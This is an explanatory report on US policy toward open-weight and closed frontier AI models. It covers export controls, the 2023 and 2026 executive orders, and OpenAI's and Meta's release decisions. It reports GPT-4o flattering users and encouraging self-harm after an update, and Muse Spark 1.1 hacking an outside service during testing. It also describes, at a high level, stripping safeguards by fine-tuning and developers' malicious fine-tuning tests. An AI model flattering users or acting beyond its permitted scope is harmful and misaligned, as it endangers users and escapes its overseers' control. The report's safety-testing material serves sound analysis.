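# The US Turn to Controlling Frontier AI, and What It Means for Open and Closed Models

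## What do "open" and "closed" mean, and what can a government control?

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and the developer sells or grants access to it over the internet. In 2024 and 2025 the US government declined to restrict the release of open-weight models, and in 2025 it promoted them. In 2026 it began to review the most capable closed models before release, but it left American open-weight models out of the review. It also used export law for 18 days to keep two of these closed models from foreign users. Judging that policy requires knowing what a developer hands over when it publishes a model and which government powers still work afterward.

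### Weights, training and running a model

The models behind services such as ChatGPT are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and together the weights determine what the model does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, describes how developers set the weights. They feed the network enormous quantities of text, images or audio, and when it makes mistakes an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. This first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a later stage the developer refines the model for particular uses and usually trains it to refuse harmful requests. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build from scratch. The finished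 model is a very large set of numbers, which a computer can store and copy like any other file.

Running a model means using those weights to compute an answer to a question. This also takes chips, though far fewer for one user than training took. The calculation involved in training or running a model is usually called compute. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer's help. With hosted access, the user sends a request to someone else's servers, which run the model and send back only the answer.

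Some safeguards are refusals trained into the weights, and others are separate programs that screen requests and answers. A company that hosts its own model controls both. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the screening programs and then try to remove the refusals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls the first step trivial.

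The usual way to do that is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Most fine-tuning is harmless, such as adapting a model to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes at a small fraction of the original cost. But the same technique can teach a model to comply where it used to refuse, and Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning, on enough data, can undo any model's safeguards. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users did this without noticing, and standard tests often missed the change.

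Distillation does not require access to the original model's weights. A developer collects answers from a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to imitate them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art teacher. Distillation cannot by itself advance the state of the art, since it needs an existing teacher, but it spreads abilities quickly. It also works on closed models, so a company can keep its weights private and still lose some of its lead. American companies have long accused Chinese rivals of distilling their models (Gonzalez, 2026, *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies*).

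### From internal use to open source

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) also calls the choice between open and closed a "false dichotomy". For policy, the most important difference between the levels is how much the developer can still do after release.

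A developer that uses a model only inside the company keeps full control of it. The developer can monitor every use, change the model and switch it off. Outsiders may not know the model exists.

Many developers then give selected partners access, normally through the developer's own servers. The developer knows who the partners are and can cut any of them off. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (2024) recommends this stage because the developer can easily update or shut down every running copy, and has time to find faults while few people are exposed to them.

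Public hosted access opens the same servers to everyone, through an app or through an interface that other companies' software can call. Some developers also let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's machines. The developer can check who its customers are, monitor them for misuse, refuse requests, close accounts, add filters and withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o. After an update in April 2025, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Hosted models are still not secure, because users find prompts that get round the safeguards and researchers have removed safeguards through the fine-tuning services. But when the developer has a fix, it can apply it for every user at once.

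All of these models count as closed, and they stay closed only as long as nobody steals their weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025 but warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up almost all control over how the model is used. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, and Casper and colleagues put its downloads from a single website at over 3 million a month. OpenAI cannot do to that model what it did to GPT-4o. It can take down its own download page, publish a better version and ask people to switch, but it cannot see what users do with their copies, refuse their requests or make them install an update. If it also runs the model on its own servers, it can police use only there. Lasting safeguards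 therefore have to be built in before release, for instance by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. So far, this has markedly reduced some models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons, but one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective.

A licence can forbid certain uses, but the developer has to find a violator before it can enforce the terms. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's models despite a licence that expressly prohibited it. Copies also cross borders, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a concern that all countries share.

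Most of these models are not open source, although people often call them that. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, has also published one for AI. This definition requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Meta's Llama models don't meet the definition because their licences restrict use and Meta doesn't release the training code. The difference matters a great deal to a scientist who wants to reproduce a model, but less to a government worried about misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model.

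### Export controls, licences and the Entity List

Several of the powers Washington has used on AI come from export control law, which requires a government licence before certain goods, software or technology go to foreign places or persons. According to *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), the Treasury runs sanctions, the State Department controls weapons, and the Commerce Department controls "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles advanced chips and commercial AI models. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations, include a list of restricted items, each with a classification number. An American product that is not on the list may still need a licence because of who will receive it or how they will use it.

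US export rules count the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"). They generally don't cover technology that has already been made public without restriction (the "published exclusion").

A licence is BIS's permission for a transaction that would otherwise be prohibited. The exporter applies, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State can each recommend approval or denial. If they disagree, the case goes to a dispute process. BIS then approves the application, denies it or returns it without action, and it may attach conditions. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a study by Congress's auditors, found that BIS's licensing branch had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, although BIS reported a much larger workload. Officials at the other departments also told the auditors that BIS had sometimes removed agreed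 conditions without consulting them. BIS answered that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

A control's strictness depends heavily on how BIS reviews license applications. Under a "presumption of denial", an exporter should expect a refusal, while under case-by-case review it has a real chance of approval. The government can tighten or loosen a control considerably by changing the review policy, without changing the list of restricted items.

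The Entity List restricts exports to particular recipients, namely foreign companies, research institutes and other parties that the government reasonably believes are involved, or at significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Under BIS rules, nobody may send a listed party the items specified in its entry without a licence, and almost none of the usual exceptions apply. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury generally decides who goes on the list.

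Listed companies can still receive US exports if the government grants a licence. According to BIS's *FY 2025 Annual Report*, the Biden administration granted over 2,100 licences for listed companies, most of them for the Chinese firms SMIC and Huawei, while the Trump administration granted 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. The report uses these figures to praise the current administration, but the difference is still large when measured by month, at roughly 44 licences a month over Biden's four-year term and fewer than two a month under Trump.

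The list also restricts only what goes to a listed company. The encyclopedia entry *Entity List* notes that Americans may still buy from one. Adding a Chinese AI developer to the list would therefore not by itself stop anyone in the United States from downloading that developer's weights.

### Where a government can step in

Chips are the earliest point of control, because every large model needs them. The Trump administration restricted exports of certain companies' AI chips in April 2025. In January 2026 it relaxed the controls on some advanced chips, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exporters that meet set conditions, according to the law firm Miller Chevalier. These controls make training and large-scale hosting harder abroad, whether or not the developer plans to release the weights.

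A government can also regulate training itself. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set reporting requirements for developers of advanced models. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

Before a model is released, a government can ask to test it or forbid its publication. The review of closed models is based on Executive Order 14409 of 2026, which the law firm Faegre Drinker lists as "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Where no such review applies, the developer alone decides whether to release the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel describe in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* how OpenAI made this decision for gpt-oss. It delayed the release in July 2025, fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. That is a judgment of marginal risk,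 the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools. The weakness of judging releases this way is that a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Hundreds of altered copies without safeguards appeared after the release, and within weeks the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

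A government can order a company to stop offering a hosted model, as the US government did with the two closed models in 2026. It could give the same order to an American company that hosts an open-weight model, but that company's customers could download the weights or find a host in another country.

A government could also target the websites that distribute weights. For example, it could require Hugging Face, which carried more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, to delete one that criminals had adapted for fraud. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal as a significant barrier for casual wrongdoers. Determined ones can still use copies that people have saved or posted elsewhere.

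Finally, a government can act against a foreign company. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that an interagency panel had approved adding those companies to the Entity List, but that the administration had held back to avoid friction with Beijing. The administration did restrict the government's own use of DeepSeek, through an order that the Department of Homeland Security issued in late July and made public on October 19, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026) adds that most civilian agencies must remove both the company's models and any technology developed with them. As described, the order covers downloaded weights and models derived from them as well as DeepSeek's own app, but only inside the government.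 Outside government, BIS has a separate power over foreign technology in American supply chains, which it used in January 2025 to prohibit certain sales and imports of internet-connected cars with Chinese or Russian components.

A government has most of its leverage over an open-weight model before the weights are published, but it keeps its leverage over a closed model for as long as the service runs.

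| Lever | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, for training and large-scale use; published weights still run on chips people already have | Yes, for training and hosting |
| Training | Yes | Yes |
| Release | Yes, but only before publication; the 2026 review leaves out American open-weight models | Yes |
| Hosted access | In part: hosts under US jurisdiction, not private copies | Yes |
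| Hosting platforms | In part: public downloads, not saved copies | No, since there are no public weights to remove |
| Foreign companies | In part: supplies to the company and use by agencies, not most copies already downloaded | Yes: supplies to the company and use of its service |

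## What was American policy on open models before 2026?

Between October 2023 and July 2025, the federal government studied open-weight models, wrote an export rule that exempted them, dropped that rule, and then began to promote open models. The Biden administration decided not to restrict them but said new evidence could change that decision. The Trump administration made it a national goal to have leading American open models.

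### The 2023 order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on October 30, 2023. It concentrated on "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to perform well at them. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

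Biden used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to have the Commerce Department make the developers of these models report to the government. They had to describe their training plans, explain who held the weights and how they protected them, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Until Commerce wrote its own technical definition, the duty covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

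Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report. A cluster of that size running at full speed would take about 11.6 days to reach the 10^26 threshold.

These duties to inform the government applied whether or not a developer meant to publish its weights. The order didn't require anyone to get permission before a release. A separate section on open weights cited "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks" and gave Commerce 270 days to consult the public and send the president a report with recommendations.

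### The NTIA study

The job went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. It asked for comments in February 2024, received 332, and on July 30 published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (NTIA, 2024). It advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time" but to watch for risks and prepare to act on them.

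NTIA counted only marginal risk, meaning the risk that new open weights add beyond that of closed models, other technologies such as search engines, and weights already in circulation. It found little firm evidence in either direction. It concluded that no model then available, open or closed, gave more help with weapons than a person could already find on the internet. Knowing how to design a weapon might not be the hardest part, since producing the pathogen or chemical takes expertise and laboratory equipment. NTIA called the added risk from hacking unclear and thought that the largest part of it in the near term might be phishing, which tricks people into revealing passwords or other secrets. Open models also helped defenders, because a company could use one to analyse sensitive data without sending it to an outside firm.

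These findings covered the models of mid-2024, and NTIA acknowledged that they showed little about later ones. Researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after a dangerous model was out, when nobody could recall its weights. NTIA illustrated the difficulty of recall with the French company Mistral, which had distributed its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

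NTIA compared three policies. The first was to restrict the weights of some models, for instance by banning publication, controlling exports or requiring developers to widen access in stages. This could keep dangerous abilities from criminals and rival states. But it would slow research, including safety research, and might push investment and talent to more permissive countries. It would achieve little if other countries kept publishing similar models. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software.

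A size limit would also miss some of the worst existing uses, because people were making sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images with open models well below 10 billion parameters. Size was becoming a poor guide to ability too. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat its older 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a number of tests, though only the older model was large enough to meet the order's definition.

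At the other extreme, the government could leave open models alone or actively promote them. This would burden developers least but make it harder for officials to understand or respond to new risks. NTIA chose the middle course of monitoring. The government would list specific risks, choose warning signs for each, set thresholds, and decide in advance what it might do if a warning sign crossed its threshold. It could still impose restrictions, but NTIA wanted "significant evidence of risk" first. NTIA's *Recommendations* names the Export Administration Act as a possible legal basis for restrictions but does not examine whether it would work.

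The plan depended on testing closed models, partly to prepare for open ones. NTIA expected open models to match the abilities of leading closed ones within months or years, and it called this delay the "policymaking runway". If a closed model gained a dangerous ability, officials would have roughly that long to decide what to do before an open model had it too. NTIA therefore wanted audits of the most capable closed models, and it thought the government should require these audits where it had the authority. It also wanted criteria for deciding which powerful models should be tested before their developers published the weights.

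NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. This was the main weakness of its advice to wait for evidence, which works only if someone collects the evidence and can act on it in time. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo nevertheless presented the report as "embracing openness" in the announcement by NTIA (2024).

### The AI Diffusion Rule

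Less than six months later, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS brought model weights under export control with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, and companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it. Much of the rule concerned advanced chips, but it also added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the list of restricted items, as ECCN 4E091. The law firm Steptoe, in *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, describes this as the first export control on AI model weights.

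The entry covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), from the law firm WilmerHale, explains that later training counted toward the total, so a developer could not stay under the threshold by calling part of the work fine-tuning. Exporting the weights to any country required a licence, and BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial, according to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

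In practice, the rule was looser for American companies. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes an exception that let companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries export model weights without a licence, but not to countries under an arms embargo, which include China. BIS also set security conditions for storing the most advanced American weights abroad.

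BIS wrote the exclusion for published models into the new entry, so open weights were exempt. It also exempted some closed models, since there is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download a better one. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe these as closed models "less powerful" than the most advanced open one, even if they passed 10^26 operations. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* gives a more exact test, under which a closed model was exempt if its training took fewer operations than that of the most advanced published model. The threshold for controlling closed models would therefore rise as open models were trained with more computation.

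Closed models built from open ones were also exempt from the controls, unless the developer's additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher.

Suppose, for example, that the most advanced published model so far took 1 × 10^26 operations to train. One American company then builds a closed model using 3 × 10^26 operations. Another uses a more efficient method to build an equally capable model with only 2 × 10^26 operations, and plans to publish the weights.

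The closed model falls under the rule. Its developer can send the weights to a data centre in Japan under the exception for American companies, if it meets the security conditions. It would need a licence to send them to a laboratory in China, and would probably be refused. The other company can post its weights on a public website without a licence, and the same Chinese laboratory can download them immediately. That company would still need a licence to send the laboratory unpublished weights privately.

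In this example, BIS still restricts the closed model's weights after the open model is published, even though the two are equally capable and the open one is free to everyone. The closed model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, more than the 2 × 10^26 used for the most advanced published model. If the closed model had taken 1.5 × 10^26, publication of the open model would have lifted the restriction immediately. The rule measured a model's power by the amount of computation used to train it, so a company with a less efficient training method could face a control that a rival with an equally capable model did not.

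BIS knowingly accepted a risk by letting developers publish weights without a licence. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay critical of the rule, quotes the agency's judgement that the economic and social benefits of doing so "currently outweigh the risks". The rule could slow the spread of the most capable weights, but only while the best closed models were ahead of the open ones. They were ahead at the time, so the essay goes too far in calling the control largely symbolic because of its exemptions.

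BIS's reasoning was also in tension with its exemption for open weights. In the rule's preamble, which FR Tracker (2025) reproduces, BIS warned that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks. It expected large benefits from the same models "in the hands of validated entities operating under secure conditions", but anyone can use a published model under whatever conditions they choose. The exemption therefore had to rest on the judgement that the open models of early 2025 were not yet dangerous enough to control, and the word "currently" left BIS free to change its mind.

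### The Trump administration's first year

President Trump rescinded the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He did so through Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the Congressional Research Service, which works for Congress. The rescission ended the order's reporting duty, which had been one of the government's ways to learn about a powerful model before its release. The report also notes that some of the tasks in Trump's 2026 AI order resemble those in the order he rescinded.

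Vice President JD Vance explained the new approach at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (GZERO Media, 2025). His first point in the remarks published in *Four Pillars Roundup* (Boston Global Forum, 2025) was that American AI should remain the "gold standard" worldwide and the United States other countries' preferred partner. His second was that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

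Neither point singled out open or closed models. Vance also said that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. In Grabien's transcript of that passage, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he promises to block such efforts "full stop" and to safeguard American AI. So from the start, the administration objected to safety regulation but was willing to protect American technology from foreign rivals.

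Then, on May 13, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, Commerce announced that it would rescind it. *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told enforcement staff not to apply the rule. According to Steptoe, the administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries.

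The announcement did not repeal the rule. Commerce said a formal notice and a replacement would follow, and the official record from BIS (2025) links the rule to a planned regulation titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". Companies never had to comply with the control on closed weights. The withdrawal changed very little for open models, because the rule had exempted them.

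The White House made its case for open models on July 23, 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025). The law firm Loeb & Loeb notes in *What To Know About "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025) that the plan grew out of Executive Order 14179, which Trump had signed that January. In a section titled "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI", the White House argued that open models let start-ups build products without depending on a closed provider, suit businesses and government bodies that cannot send sensitive data to an outside company, and give academic researchers the access that rigorous experiments often require.

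NTIA had made similar points a year earlier, but the White House put more weight on international competition. It called for "leading open models founded on American values" and argued that such models could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research (FedScoop, 2025), which it said gave them "geostrategic value". The United States benefits when foreign universities and companies that build on free models use American ones.

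This is a reason to want American open models to succeed, but it doesn't help an official decide whether a particular model is safe to publish. Open release can also help China, because a Chinese company can download American weights as easily as an ally can. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the United States shared, and called the plan's support for open models unexpected. The White House still let developers decide whether and how to release their models, and said that the government should create a supportive environment for open ones.

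### What the two administrations had in common

Neither administration limited the publication of weights, leaving the final decision about release to developers. Both saw open models as useful to small companies and researchers, and their attitudes differed less than their tone. NTIA had also wanted the government to support openness, and had suggested using fiscal policy to do so, while monitoring the risks.

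NTIA and BIS each based their decisions not to restrict open models on the evidence available at the time, and NTIA described the steps that could lead to a restriction. The Action Plan made a case for open models but set no threshold at which the government would reconsider.

The Biden and Trump administrations differed more on closed models. Biden's officials required reports on the most powerful models and tried to require licenses for exporting closed weights. By mid-May 2025 the Trump administration had cancelled the reporting requirement and stopped enforcing the export rule, which left closed weights about as free of federal control as open ones. In 2026 it began to control closed models but left American open ones out of the review, returning to the distinction BIS had drawn between open and closed models in January 2025.

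## What have American AI leaders conceded about openness?

Both administrations let developers decide whether to publish weights, and the developers repeatedly changed their positions. OpenAI stopped publishing its best models and said it had once been too open, but less than two years later its chief executive said it had been too closed. Meta campaigned for open models in 2024, kept its newest model closed in April 2026, and published the weights of a later version that October. Both companies ended up publishing a capable model while keeping their best one closed. They usually gave safety as the reason for closing models, but most of these changes also suited their business at the time.

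### OpenAI's turn away from openness

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that promised to share its research. It first withheld a full model in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for the time. The company feared that people would use the model to generate fake news, impersonate others and automate spam, so it published a version about a twelfth of the size, followed by larger ones in May and August. In November it released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and said it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse.

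The staged release gave OpenAI time to look for misuse while only weaker versions were public. It didn't stop others from catching up, and in August two young researchers published their own model of the same size as the full GPT-2. A commercial motive is hard to find, because OpenAI had no product based on GPT-2 and gave the whole model away within nine months.

OpenAI created a for-profit arm in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. In 2020, OpenAI sold hosted access to its GPT-3 model without releasing the weights. It gave three reasons: the revenue would pay for research, the model was too large for most outsiders to run, and a hosted service would make it easier to respond to misuse.

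When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also withheld the model's size and training method. Its technical report cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. In an interview The Verge published the day after the launch, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, was asked why the company had changed its approach to sharing research. He answered, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." Fortune (2023) also quotes his argument that if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can learn any intellectual task a human can, is going to be extremely powerful, it makes no sense to open-source it. The blogger Boucher reproduces a longer version of the quotation, in which Sutskever predicted that this would be obvious to everyone within a few years.

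Sutskever was talking mainly about future models. In a talk published that April, he said current models were not that capable, according to the summary in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023). He acknowledged that open models prevent power from concentrating in the companies that build AI, but he thought it would be irresponsible to publish the powerful models still to come.

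He told The Verge that competition was then a bigger reason for secrecy than safety, though he expected that to change. Analytics India Magazine's *Stop Questioning OpenAI's Open-Source Policy* also reports that he put staying ahead of competitors first.

Still, Sutskever had made the safety argument for secrecy long before GPT-4, when OpenAI had no product to protect. In a January 2016 email, which OpenAI published in 2024 during a legal fight with its co-founder Elon Musk, he wrote that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy in the meantime because it helped with recruitment, so the earlier openness was partly self-interested too.

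Boucher objects that if AI is going to be that powerful, a for-profit company should not control it. He has a point, because Sutskever's argument is a reason to limit who holds the weights, but it doesn't show that the company selling access should be the one to hold them.

### Altman and "the wrong side of history"

On January 31, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and several colleagues answered questions from the public on Reddit. According to Vice, one person asked Altman whether he would consider "releasing some model weights, and publishing some research". Altman said the company was discussing it and added, "I personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said OpenAI needed a different open-source strategy, but that not everyone there agreed with him and it was not the company's highest priority.

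Altman was giving a personal opinion about strategy. He did not withdraw Sutskever's warning about powerful future models or explain why he thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side.

The timing suggests a commercial reason. Eleven days earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had published the weights of R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's best reasoning models. *CEO Sam Altman admits to OpenAI being on 'wrong side of history'* (D'Cruze, 2025) reports that Altman acknowledged in the same session that competitors such as DeepSeek had narrowed OpenAI's lead. A TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman* adds that OpenAI was trying to improve its relations with Washington and was reportedly preparing one of the largest financing rounds in history. A friendlier attitude to open models could help with all three. But Altman may also have held this view for some time, and DeepSeek's success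 may have made it easier to express publicly.

OpenAI followed through in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes two kinds of malicious fine-tuning that the company's researchers tried before the release. Both used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task. The researchers trained gpt-oss on tasks related to creating biological threats while letting it browse the web, and separately trained it to write and run code in hacking exercises.

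Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that was itself below OpenAI's "High" level for biological and cyber risk. gpt-oss might have added slightly to the biological capabilities already available from other open models. The researchers say these results contributed to the decision to release it.

The tests help explain why OpenAI thought it could release gpt-oss, but not why it wanted to. The comparison with o3 also matters commercially, because a free model draws fewer customers away from OpenAI's paid models if it is weaker than they are. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI launched a stronger, closed model, GPT-5. Altman's concession therefore changed what OpenAI did with a weaker model, but its most capable model stayed closed, as Sutskever had recommended.

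### Zuckerberg's case for open source

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known argument for openness in July 2024, in a letter titled "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He published it with Llama 3.1, whose largest version was then one of the strongest open-weight models. He argued that open models would spread power more widely and be safer because more people could examine them. He also thought that closing American models would do little to keep them from China, since spies could steal the weights.

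Zuckerberg was just as direct in the letter about Meta's interests. He wrote that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving Llama away did not undercut its revenue as it would a closed provider's. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's technology, as Meta's phone apps had depended on Apple's rules. He had never promised to publish everything, and in an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said Meta would stop if a model's abilities changed so much that releasing it seemed irresponsible.

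A year later he gave that reservation more weight. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of July 30, 2025, he wrote that AI far more capable than humans would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". SiliconANGLE (2025) contrasted this with his earlier support for open source, and Nolan (2025) took it as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back its open-source releases.

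Zuckerberg did not name a particular danger in that passage, and Meta's business position had changed since 2024. *Life After Llama* says critics had accused Meta of letting benchmark answers into the training data for Llama 4. In June 2025 Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49 percent stake in the data company Scale AI and hired its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. Meta then offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A company spending that much has more reason to charge for the results or keep them from its rivals. The letter does not show whether this influenced Zuckerberg, whose caution was also consistent with what he had told Patel.

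### Meta's Muse models

Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's new laboratory, on April 8, 2026. It did not release the weights, and it limited outside developers' access to a private preview for selected partners. Fortune (2026) noted that this made the model more proprietary than its rivals' paid models. Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

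Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, gives a substantial safety reason for caution. Meta judged that the model without safeguards reached the company's "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons. The model scored well above human experts on biological knowledge and on solving laboratory problems. Meta could not rule out that it would substantially help someone carry out one of the attacks described in the company's safety policy. Meta rated the risk remaining after safeguards as "moderate or lower" and approved the model for its own Meta AI service.

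That approval relied on Meta keeping the weights private. The safeguards included refusing dangerous requests, detecting people who kept trying to misuse the model, and looking for suspicious patterns in users' activity over time. None of these would reliably work if Meta published the weights.

*Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) reports that Wang said Muse Spark "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". Meta tested a version of the model without safety training, which gives some idea of what it could do without refusals. Unlike OpenAI with gpt-oss, Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning, because it assumed that users would not have the weights.

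Some of Meta's own results make the safety case less clear-cut. The company compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on tasks that an attacker would have to complete:

| Tasks | Muse Spark | Strongest of the three open models |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring, producing and delivering chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Acquiring, producing and delivering biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 |

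By this measure, publishing Muse Spark would have added some chemical risk but little to the other risks, because a similarly capable open model was already available. The comparison is only one part of Meta's testing, and malicious fine-tuning might have made Muse Spark considerably more dangerous. Still, a "high risk" rating describes what a model can do, not how much risk publishing it would add.

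Meta's safety concerns grew in July with the next version, Muse Spark 1.1. Before safeguards were applied, Meta could not rule out "high risk" in cybersecurity either, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). The model also hacked an outside service during testing. The Next Web's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* attributes the incident largely to a testing contractor that had left its systems online with safeguards disabled.

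A month later Meta turned back toward openness. On August 10 it released Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters, under a permissive licence. It also promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI strategy* (2026).

In an essay published the same day, Zuckerberg again argued that AI should not be in the hands of a few. He rejected the idea that only "an extreme concentration of power" could make AI safe (Griffin and Wagner, 2026, *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*). Sutskever had raised the same worry in 2023 but reached the opposite conclusion about the most powerful models. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, rejected Meta's approach altogether. He told Fortune (2026)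 that it would end in "human replacement and disempowerment" and called for governments to facilitate a pause in advanced AI development.

Advertising still paid for most of this. PPC Land puts Meta's quarterly advertising revenue at $59.36 billion and notes that the word "advertising" never appears in the essay. Zuckerberg reasoned in 2024 that a good free model threatens companies that depend on selling access more than it threatens Meta, and that reasoning therefore still applied.

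Meta kept its promise, but took just over nine weeks. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), dated October 15, announced that anyone could download the weights of an 816-billion-parameter model. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this was the promised version.

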